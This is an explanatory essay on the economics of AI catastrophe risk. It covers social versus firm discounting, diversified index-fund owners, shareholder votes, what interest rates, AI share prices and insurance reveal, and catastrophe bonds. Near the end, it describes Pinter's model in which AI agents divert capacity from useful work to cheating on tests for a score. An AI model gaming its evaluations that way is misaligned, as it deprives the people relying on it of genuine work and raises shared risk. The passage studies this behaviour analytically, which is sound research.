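The Ramsey rule also gives a reason against a low social rate. If AI makes people much richer, an extra dollar will be worth less to them, so society should discount the future more steeply. With Freeman and Groom's δ and η, growth of 5 per cent a year gives a social rate of about 7 per cent, and growth of a little over 9 per cent gives 12 per cent, which is a typical firm's rate.

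| | Society's best spending at 3% | Society's best spending at 7% | Firm's best spending at 12%, if it bears the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in 10 years | $67 billion | $61 billion | $55 billion |
| Catastrophe in 100 years | $29 billion | nothing | nothing |

For a threat a century away, 5 per cent growth would eliminate the gap, because society, like the firm, would spend nothing now. For a threat a decade away, the same growth would close slightly less than half of the gap. Even if society used the firm's 12 per cent discount rate, it should still spend $55 billion to prevent a catastrophe ten years away. The case for much more prevention than a $1 trillion firm would choose therefore doesn't depend on a low discount rate.

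Fast growth would probably raise firms' rates as well, because they would have to pay more to borrow. Gormsen and Huber found that companies barely adjust their discount rates within two years of a change in their cost of capital, but pass on nearly all of it after more than five. The gap might therefore narrow at first and then widen again. (Whether today's interest rates show that investors expect such growth is a separate question.)

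The calculation also assumes that the loss stays at $100 trillion however rich people become. Most of the loss would be lives, and richer people pay more to avoid a given risk of death. If consumption grew by 10 per cent a year and the value of a statistical life rose at the same pace, the Ramsey rate would be 13 per cent, but the loss would also grow by 10 per cent a year, which would offset most of the discounting. The best amount for society to spend would again be about $67 billion. A firm that bore the whole loss and discounted it at 12 per cent would spend slightly more than that, while a firm that could lose only $1 trillion would still spend nothing.

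## Diversified investors who own the whole market

The worked example assumes that the owners of a $1 trillion developer can lose no more than $1 trillion. Many of them have much more at stake, because they also own shares in banks, airlines, hospital chains and thousands of other companies that a catastrophe would damage. A universal owner is an investor so diversified that when one company damages others, the investor's own portfolio loses value. Such an investor might want a developer to be careful even if that reduces the developer's profits.

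*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) traces the term "universal owner" to the 1990s, when writers had pension funds in mind. James Hawley and Andrew Williams proposed a large public role for universal owners in their 2000 book *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*. Today the usual candidates are index funds, which hold shares in every company in an index such as the S&P 500. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst 2019) reports that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 25 per cent of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

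### Why the size of the stake cancels out

Suppose a fund owns 1 per cent of every company. When a developer spends s on safety, the fund bears 1 per cent of the cost. It also bears 1 per cent of whatever companies lose in a catastrophe. The fund therefore wants the developer to minimise

0.01 × s + p(s) × 0.01 × (loss to all companies)

The 1 per cent appears in both terms, so it cancels out, and the fund wants the same safety spending as someone who owned every company outright.

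Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's listed companies are worth $120 trillion, and that a fall in their value makes up $30 trillion of the $100 trillion loss in the worked example. The fund would want the developer to spend $54 billion, leaving a risk of about 0.05 per cent. The developer alone would spend $4.7 billion, leaving a risk of 1.4 per cent. The best amount for society is $71 billion.

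Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, applies this reasoning to climate change. Suppose BlackRock made Exxon and Chevron cut their emissions by 40 per cent, and their shares fell by 20 per cent. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on those shares. But according to a standard economic model of the climate, the cut would spare its whole portfolio $9.7 billion of damage, so BlackRock would gain overall. Condon admits that this is an oversimplification. Gordon mentions the objection that other oil producers might pump more. If an AI developer gave up some of its work, its rivals might likewise take it over.

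Gordon focuses on risk more than on average returns. Owning many companies protects investors against one company's failure, but not against a shock that hits all of them. Gordon therefore wants index funds to concentrate on such shocks, for example by opposing shareholders who push a large bank to take more risk. AI may fit this argument better than climate change does, because a single AI developer's mistake could damage the whole market, as Lehman Brothers' failure did in 2008, while no single company's emissions could.

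### Who pays for the campaign

A diversified fund shares the cost of a developer's safety work with every other shareholder, but it pays the whole cost of its own campaign for that work. If the developer raised its safety spending from $4.7 billion to $54 billion, shareholders everywhere would together gain about $370 billion on average. A campaign with a 1 per cent chance of achieving this would be worth $3.7 billion to all shareholders, but only $37 million to a fund that owned 1 per cent of the market.

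The fund's manager has even less to gain. If it charged investors 0.1 per cent of assets a year, an extra $37 million in the fund would bring it $37,000 a year. Bebchuk and Hirst point out that rival funds tracking the same index would rise in value just as much without spending anything, so the campaign wouldn't help the manager attract customers either.

Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three big managers spend a negligible share of their fees on overseeing the companies they own, and talk privately with only a small minority of them. The managers also have reasons to avoid quarrels with those companies, since they want business from them, such as running staff pension plans, and fear that politicians would restrict them if they used their power too openly. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that a sense of duty or concern for reputation can sometimes outweigh these incentives.

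### What a portfolio leaves out

Share prices are a poor measure of human losses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks but reached a new record in August 2020, before most U.S. deaths from the disease had occurred.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) shows that portfolios also leave out much of the world. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 per cent of the world's people and 15 per cent of its output, but provide only 8 per cent of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. A pandemic that killed millions of people in those regions might barely affect the funds.

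Tallarita also calculates how much a high discount rate weakens investors' concern for the distant future. An investor that owns 1 per cent of the world economy and discounts the future at 2 per cent a year would pay $809 million today to bring the market $1 trillion of climate benefits in 2150. At 7 per cent, it would pay only about $2 million. If the benefits came in ten years, as they might with AI, it would pay $8.2 billion at the lower rate and $5.1 billion at the higher one.

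### Owning the AI boom

At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500. Active investors have also put money into AI. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutional investors in which 96 per cent said they were investing in AI.

Paying for more safety research costs a universal owner little, but because of this concentration, delaying AI could cost it a lot. Suppose AI companies make up a quarter of the $120 trillion market, and a year's delay would lower their value by 5 per cent, or $1.5 trillion. With $30 trillion of company value at stake in a catastrophe, the owner would accept the delay only if it lowered the risk by at least 5 percentage points, which is more than the entire 2 per cent risk in the worked example. For society, with $100 trillion at stake, a reduction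 of 1.5 points would be enough to justify the delay, leaving aside what customers would lose by waiting.

A universal owner also has less reason than a developer to dislike an expensive race. When developers compete to buy more chips, much of the money goes to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which the universal owner also owns shares in.

### Rivals with the same owners

Shared ownership could still weaken the race between developers. If Google wins a customer from Microsoft, a fund that owns both companies gains little. In Gan's model of the race, three developers accept a month's delay only if it would lower the total hazard by at least 8.3 per cent when all of them delay. Suppose each developer gave its rivals' profits a weight of w, where 1 means that they count as much as its own. The required reduction would become

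[N × r + (1 − w) × κ(N − 1)π] / [1 + w(N − 1)]

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the contest's sensitivity to a head start, and π is the prize's share of what they stand to gain. If w is 0.1, the threshold falls to about 6.3 per cent, and if w is 0.5 it falls to about 2.3 per cent. The top line shrinks because taking business from a rival becomes less attractive. The bottom line grows because each developer counts more of the harm that its own accidents would do to the others.

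It isn't clear that companies behave this way. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that shared ownership had raised U.S. airline fares by 3 to 7 per cent, but other economists dispute the result. Condon cites studies of a possible mechanism. They found that companies with more owners in common are less likely to pay their managers for beating competitors.

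If shared ownership does weaken competition, it may also break competition law. Gordon's defence is that preventing an economy-wide disaster helps consumers and workers as well as shareholders. This argument is stronger for safety testing than for a slowdown, which would make customers wait longer for better AI. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street under competition law, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal.

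### Votes that don't decide anything

Universal owners can't outvote the people who control most of the leading developers. Outside shareholders have a minority of the votes at Anthropic and can't choose OpenAI's directors, and the founders of Google and Meta hold shares with ten votes each. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. One that would have given every share a single vote got 31 per cent of the vote. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), it would have got an estimated 96 per cent without the ten-vote shares. Shareholders have more say at Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and have no ten-vote shares.

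Tallarita found a similar obstacle among the 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global share index. Insiders owned more than 5 per cent of the shares in two-thirds of these companies. In 94 per cent of those outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders owned more than 20 per cent.

The law limits what directors can do for universal owners. Shareholders who don't control a company can vote however they like, but its directors must act in that company's interests. Gordon (2023) asks why directors may run a company for the benefit of a controlling shareholder but not for diversified ones. He cites a case in which the oil company Sinclair took large dividends from a subsidiary to pay for its own exploration. The comparison is imperfect, because the subsidiary's other shareholders received the same dividends per share, but if an AI developer gave up profit to protect airlines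 and banks, a shareholder who owned no airlines or banks would get nothing in return.

Fund managers also have conflicting duties to customers of different funds. A manager that runs both a whole-market fund and a technology fund might help the first and hurt the second by asking AI developers to slow down. Tallarita estimates that many of the index funds with the largest holdings in Exxon would lose money from a climate measure that helped the market as a whole. Condon notes that pension funds mostly avoid this problem because all their members share one portfolio.

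### What the big managers did about carbon

Carbon emissions provide the best evidence of whether universal owners change companies' behaviour. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2020) covers about 8,000 companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were more likely to hold talks with large polluters, and companies later emitted less if the three managers owned more of their shares. In the working-paper version, emissions were about 2 per cent lower for a one-standard-deviation increase in the three managers' holdings.

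The researchers tested whether ownership caused the fall by looking at companies near the boundary between two stock indexes. Which index such a company joins depends partly on luck, but joining the one for smaller companies tends to bring in more index-fund money. Emissions later fell at companies that gained index-fund money this way.

This is fairly good evidence of an effect, but the effect is small. If these managers lowered the 2 per cent risk in the worked example by the same proportion, it would fall to 1.96 per cent. The results also don't show that the managers were protecting their portfolios. The researchers suggest the managers may have wanted to attract customers who care about the climate, and the effect grew as public pressure increased after the 2015 Paris Agreement. Companies may also lower their emissions by selling dirty assets to private buyers, who may then pollute more.

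Azar and colleagues acknowledge that the three managers gave climate proposals relatively little support in their votes. BlackRock reported backing about 4 per cent of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024, and Vanguard reported backing none at U.S. companies that proxy season.

### What investors have asked of AI companies

In 2025, shareholders voted on 18 proposals about AI. Majority Action, which campaigns for investors to hold companies to account, reports that eight won more than 20 per cent of independent shareholders' votes, and five won more than 30 per cent. In 2026, Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* counted eight AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, IBM and Walmart. The IBM proposal got 2.4 per cent. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* reports that Meta's shareholders rejected all ten proposals on their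 ballot by wide margins, including one on AI and data.

These proposals have mostly concerned matters such as data, energy use and human rights, so even a majority vote for them would have done little about catastrophes. They have also become easier to block. In 2026, U.S. regulators largely stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* reports that four of the twelve proposals Amazon asked to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, but none of the seven it asked to exclude in 2026 did.

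Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest U.S. asset managers or the 25 largest U.S. public pension funds mentions AI in its voting policy. Two smaller funds, in San Francisco and Vermont, do, but they consider voting against directors only after poor oversight of AI has hurt shareholders. Such votes could punish a company for a survivable catastrophe but would come too late to prevent it. The British pension fund Railpen also considers harm to society, but its report on AI concentrates on short- and medium-term risks because Railpen regards the long-term ones as "virtually unknown".

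*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the largest recent study of the subject. Its researchers held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, as well as 60 interviews, to ask what investors could achieve and what help they would need. Most participants worked on overseeing listed companies, so they had no direct vote at OpenAI, or at Anthropic before November. The researchers didn't test whether investors' efforts make developers safer.

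### Making safety a condition of capital

Alex Friedman proposes a more ambitious plan in *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda* (Irish Examiner, 2026). He wants sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments, which together manage more than $75 trillion, to make existential risk a binding part of their investment rules. Companies in high-risk fields would have to pass independent safety audits to receive investment from them. Friedman co-founded Novata, which sells data services to investors and might benefit from new reporting rules.

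The threat of a boycott would matter most to developers that need to raise money. Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work out of profits, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on investors. Even they could turn to investors outside the agreement, probably at a higher cost. If a boycott raised the yearly return a developer had to offer on an $80 billion share sale by half a percentage point, it would cost the developer $400 million a year. That would be enough to make it accept an audit, but not to make it spend an extra $49 billion on safety.

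Friedman says the plan carries no antitrust risk because a neutral non-profit would collect and publish the data, much as U.S. insurers have long pooled data on their losses. His argument is plausible for sharing data, but an agreement among investors to deny money to certain companies goes further and could lead to the same kind of lawsuit as the managers' dealings with coal companies did.

### How much of the gap such owners could close

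The table shows how much a $1 trillion developer would spend on safety if its shareholders persuaded it to give some weight to other companies' losses. In the extinction case, companies lose their entire $120 trillion value, and society loses $80 quadrillion, the value of everyone's lives.

| Weight given to other companies' losses | Spending to prevent a survivable catastrophe | Spending to prevent extinction |
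|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 1% | $8.4 billion | $16 billion |
| 10% | $24 billion | $42 billion |
| 100% | $54 billion | $74 billion |
| Best for society | $71 billion | $168 billion |

For survivable catastrophes, universal owners with full control would close about three-quarters of the gap in safety spending. Even a little influence, a weight of 1 per cent, would nearly double what the developer spends. But there is little sign that investors have even this much influence. The most realistic gains are probably in cheap precautions that don't slow AI down, such as independent audits, at companies where outside shareholders' votes count.

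For extinction, the same owners would close only about two-fifths of the gap, because almost all of the loss is lives. They would also get no credit for preventing it, because a fund that made developers spend more would report slightly lower returns in every year that people survived.

Funds would want more safety if they counted their members' lives. Suppose a pension fund has $400 billion and a million members. At $10 million each, the members' lives are worth $10 trillion, 25 times as much as their savings. If the trustees counted both, they would want the developer to spend about $121 billion to prevent extinction instead of $74 billion. But U.S. law makes it hard for trustees of private pension plans to trade financial returns for other goals, even though members who die in a catastrophe will never collect their pensions.

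## Whether market prices register the risk

Investors can press a developer to reduce a risk only if they have some idea of its size. Prices often provide that information. A company's shares fall when investors learn of a costly lawsuit, and insurance premiums rise when insurers expect more claims. If the risk of an AI catastrophe affected prices in the same way, developers might have to pay for it.

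### Why nobody can bet on extinction

Suppose a contract pays $100 if AI wipes out humanity within ten years. It is worthless to a buyer whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, because the buyer won't be alive to collect. Anyone would gladly sell it for a cent, since they would never have to pay. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, express this in terms of standard finance theory, in which the price of an asset is

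the average, over all possible futures, of (payoff × value of an extra dollar in that future)

After extinction an extra dollar has no value, so those futures add nothing to the price.

A bet can still work if the money changes hands beforehand. Someone who expects extinction can borrow, spend the money now and repay it only if everyone survives. Suppose a borrower would normally pay 3 per cent annual interest but sees a 5 per cent chance each year that everyone will die. The borrower should be willing to pay up to about 8.4 per cent (1.03 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.084). If enough people thought this way, interest rates would rise.

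Traders who foresee extinction can profit only if other investors come to agree with them in time. Suppose an inflation-linked bond makes a single payment in 30 years and yields 3 per cent a year to someone who holds it to the end. If the yield rose to 6 per cent, the bond's price would fall by 58 per cent, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But if other investors noticed the danger only at the last moment, the bet would earn almost nothing. Traders therefore have little reason to study the risk.

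### How the risk could raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less need to save, and people who expect to die have less reason to. Adding a yearly extinction risk, h, and uncertainty about growth to the Ramsey rule gives

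r = δ + h + ηg − ½η² × (variance of growth)

The last term lowers the rate because people save more when their future income is uncertain. If δ is 1 per cent, η is 1 and there is no uncertainty or extinction risk, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

Extinction risk has a much smaller effect unless it is very high. The table assumes that the ten-year real rate would otherwise be 2 per cent.

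| Chance of extinction within ten years | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 3.1% |
| 25% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% |

In the original worked example, a 2 per cent risk justifies $71 billion of safety spending. Spread over ten years, that risk would raise the interest rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be very hard to notice among the rate's ordinary movements.

The risk of a survivable catastrophe would push rates down, because a safe bond that still pays when people are poor is especially valuable. In the earlier example, a catastrophe that cut consumption by 30 per cent made an extra dollar worth 1.56 times as much. If the fall were permanent, each 1 per cent of yearly risk would lower the safe rate by about 0.56 percentage points. A 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and a 1.8 per cent yearly risk of such a catastrophe would cancel out, so investors could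 be very worried about AI without any visible change in rates.

### Evidence and exceptions

Some earlier research found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Much of it calculated real rates by subtracting an estimate of expected inflation from ordinary interest rates. Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on these bonds tended to come before faster growth, though the observations overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive. Chow and colleagues also use professional forecasts from 89 countries and the effects of news about patents, and again find that real rates rise when people expect faster growth.

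This evidence comes from ordinary growth, not growth of 30 per cent a year. The claim about extinction rests on theory and on research into how people save when their own risk of death changes.

Faster growth raises interest rates only if people value an extra dollar less when they are richer. They may not value it less if AI creates new things to buy. For example, someone might save more now to pay for a future treatment that would add decades to their life. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Growth might also fail to raise rates if people care only about having more than their neighbours.

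Neither exception applies to extinction, and the theory implies that people facing that risk should save less, because they are less likely to live to use their savings. They may not do so if they plan only for futures in which they survive, on the grounds that their plans don't matter in the others.

Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households expect the rich to control more of the AI systems that replace workers, so they compete to build up wealth first, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. According to Blockworks, a financial news company, growth in Maresca's later paper rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe rate falls almost to zero. In that model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and people who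 buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

### What rates have done since 2023

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023, when 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

It has since become harder to call interest rates low. Ten-year inflation-linked U.S. government bonds yielded 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, gave a slightly higher figure four days later. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the yield on ordinary 30-year bonds peaked at 5.66 per cent in October, though part of that yield only compensates for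 expected inflation.

It isn't clear that AI caused the rise in the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that this rate rose by about 1 percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021 to 2025, mostly before 2024. Across the three-day periods around 26 AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method could miss any news about AI that reached investors between releases.

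If 2 per cent is the normal real rate, a yield of 2.9 per cent could reflect an 8 per cent chance of extinction within ten years. It could equally reflect growth that is 0.7 points faster each year, or heavier government borrowing. The level of rates does suggest that investors don't expect explosive economic growth soon. Halperin draws this conclusion for the next decade or two in an interview that the economist Scott Sumner discusses.

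Technology companies seem to expect more from AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest U.S. technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment, buildings and other capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice as high. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

### How bond yields move when developers release models

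The effect of AI news on interest rates may be easier to identify than the effect of AI on their overall level. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on U.S. government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

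Many other events affected bonds in those years, so the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For bonds with maturities of five years or longer, changes this large were rare within 15 trading days of the random dates. With a window of 30 days on either side, the result was weaker and no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many bonds.

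They then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The predicted arrival date of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases that suggested faster progress.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if faster progress made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. Under Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, these changes would add up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, which is surprisingly large.

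They therefore consider other explanations. AI might enrich people who save most of what they gain, or make workers fear for their incomes. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They have suggested that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the cost of insuring against a U.S. government default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this.

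Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds to separate extinction from other explanations. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not affect the ratio between their prices. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so changing beliefs about extinction can't be the whole explanation.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Investors might expect open models to spread growth more widely or to be more dangerous, and either belief could raise yields.

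### AI shares as a hedge against disaster

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. As Chow and colleagues explain, AI could raise companies' profits, but extinction would end them, and higher interest rates would make distant profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia changed much around the releases.

Fear of AI can even raise the price of AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Andrew Chen, who suggests that investors may buy the shares to protect themselves against an AI disaster. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI replaces most workers, and a share pays $100 if that happens and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is $10. If η is 1.25, a worker whose income would halve in that case would value an extra dollar about 2.4 times as much as usual, and so would pay nearly $24 for the share.

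This kind of fear would help developers raise more money to spend on the technology that people fear. The protection works only if the company survives and can keep its profits, so it would fail if the company had to pay ruinous damages or if humanity went extinct.

A fall in AI shares isn't good evidence that investors fear a catastrophe. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (September 2026) described how investors had worried first that AI investments would fail, then that AI would destroy software companies, and most recently that AI shares were overvalued.

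### What insurers exclude

Insurance should put a clearer price on survivable catastrophes, because someone could collect the payout. But EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that some policies now exclude certain AI incidents and that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

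Insurers lack reliable data on losses from AI and fear that the costs could be extremely high. An insurer's refusal to cover AI is better evidence of how large a loss could be than of how likely it is. An insurer with $20 billion of capital can't safely cover a $1 trillion loss, whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Many of the claims that worry insurers also have nothing to do with catastrophes. Anthropic's largest settlement so far, for $1.5 billion, was about copyright.

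When a policy excludes AI accidents, the developer has to pay for them itself, which gives it a reason to prevent the ones it could afford to pay for. But without cover, it can't earn a lower premium by being careful. Some insurers now sell policies for AI, though most cover only a narrow set of risks. EconoFact compares AI insurance with cyberattack insurance, which became easier to buy as insurers gathered more data. For AI catastrophes, however, insurers would get the most useful data only after one had happened.

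Catastrophe bonds could put a price on the risk before any losses occur. Investors in these bonds earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Suppose a one-year bond tied to an AI disaster paid 7 per cent when safe bonds paid 5 per cent. Investors would buy it only if they thought the chance of losing everything was below about 1.9 per cent. Their money would be set aside in advance, so victims could receive it even if the developer went bankrupt. Such bonds exist for hurricanes and earthquakes, but there is no established market for bonds covering AI catastrophes.

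### Prices that restrain AI agents

Prices might also restrain AI systems directly. In the model by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, each AI agent values both its owner's profits and a score that it can raise by cheating on tests. It diverts capacity until

m × (profit from another useful unit) = (reward from another diverted unit)

where m is the share of profits that the owner expects to keep after allowing for a possible disaster.

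If agents across the economy divert more capacity, the useful capacity that remains becomes scarcer. Firms also need fewer workers at the old wage, so wages fall and useful AI work becomes more profitable. In Pinter's main illustration, halving useful capacity raises the value of an additional unit of it by about 74 per cent, which gives each agent a stronger reason to return to work.

The restraint depends on agents caring about profits, and diversion also makes a disaster more likely. If X is the total capacity diverted, the chance of a loss that hits everyone is

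q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss would destroy income but not the agents' scores. As it becomes more likely, m falls and useful work becomes less attractive compared with cheating. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle into more than one equilibrium, a state in which the agents' expectations prove correct.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a shared loss | Share of profits owners expect to keep |
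|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

These figures come from an illustration in which the loss would destroy 99 per cent of income. If agents expect little diversion, they see profits as safe and mostly do useful work. If they expect a lot, they see profits as likely to be lost and divert almost everything. The middle equilibrium is unstable because small errors in expectations grow. If agents valued their scores about 18 per cent more, only the worst equilibrium would remain, so a small change in their goals could cause a sudden collapse.

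### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Firms in the model also choose how much AI capacity to build. When they all expand, wages rise and agents divert more capacity, which makes the shared loss more likely and weakens the agents' reason to do useful work. Individual investors ignore these effects. In Pinter's one-sector example, firms build 1 unit of capacity, but about 0.86 would be best for society.

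A market with two sectors can build too little AI capacity in one of them. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that need it. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so software agents divert less of their capacity from useful work. In Pinter's example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. Adding a unit of device capacity lowers total diversion by about 0.02 units, while adding a unit of software capacity raises it by 0.63.

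The reversal depends on higher output as well as lower risk. Pinter tried 27 combinations of assumptions about how agents value their scores. A small expansion of the device sector left people better off in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The exception disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices. A small charge on capacity in both sectors helped in all 27 cases, but charging only the device sector did harm in the main example.

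Pinter's model gives reassuring estimates for today's economy, based on assessments from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. Pinter asked each for three sets of assessments, covering 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. Using the AI models' central values, agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity, and the yearly chance of a shared loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The low level of diversion is mostly an assumption supplied by the AI models, which were in effect assessing systems like themselves. In two of the 36 scenarios they proposed, the chance of a loss was about 68 and 83 per cent.

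### Mispriced and unpriced risk

A catastrophe is a mispriced risk if investors underestimate its probability, for example through disaster myopia. It is an unpriced risk if they judge the probability correctly but have no reason to pay to reduce it, because most of the loss falls on others or because no single investor can change the odds much. In Pinter's model, the economy builds too much AI capacity even though investors can buy claims that pay out after a shared loss, at prices that reflect the loss's true probability.

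Better information can correct a mispriced risk, but an unpriced one also needs liability, a tax or a rule. It is hard to tell from a developer's share price whether the risk is mispriced or unpriced, because the price reflects only the part of the loss that shareholders bear. Suppose investors in a $1 trillion developer learn that the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe is 10 per cent, not 2 per cent. Its shares should fall by about 8 per cent, or $80 billion, while the expected loss to society rises by $8 trillion. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on their first day even though its prospectus warned of existential risks. Investors may have dismissed the warning, or believed it and bought the shares for the profits they would earn if they survived.

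Long-term interest rates provide some evidence about whether investors have misjudged the risk if it is very large. If the chance of extinction within ten years were 50 per cent, a real rate of 2.9 per cent would suggest that most investors had misjudged it, unless some other force was holding rates down. If the chance is only a few per cent, we can't tell from rates whether investors have it right. We also can't tell from rates whether developers would pay to protect other people.

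Even if interest rates accurately reflected extinction risk, they would do little to make AI developers more careful. The risk would raise borrowing costs for a hospital as much as for a reckless AI company, and no developer could lower its own rate much by being careful. Higher rates would also lead developers to give less weight to future harm, so they would have less reason to prevent it.
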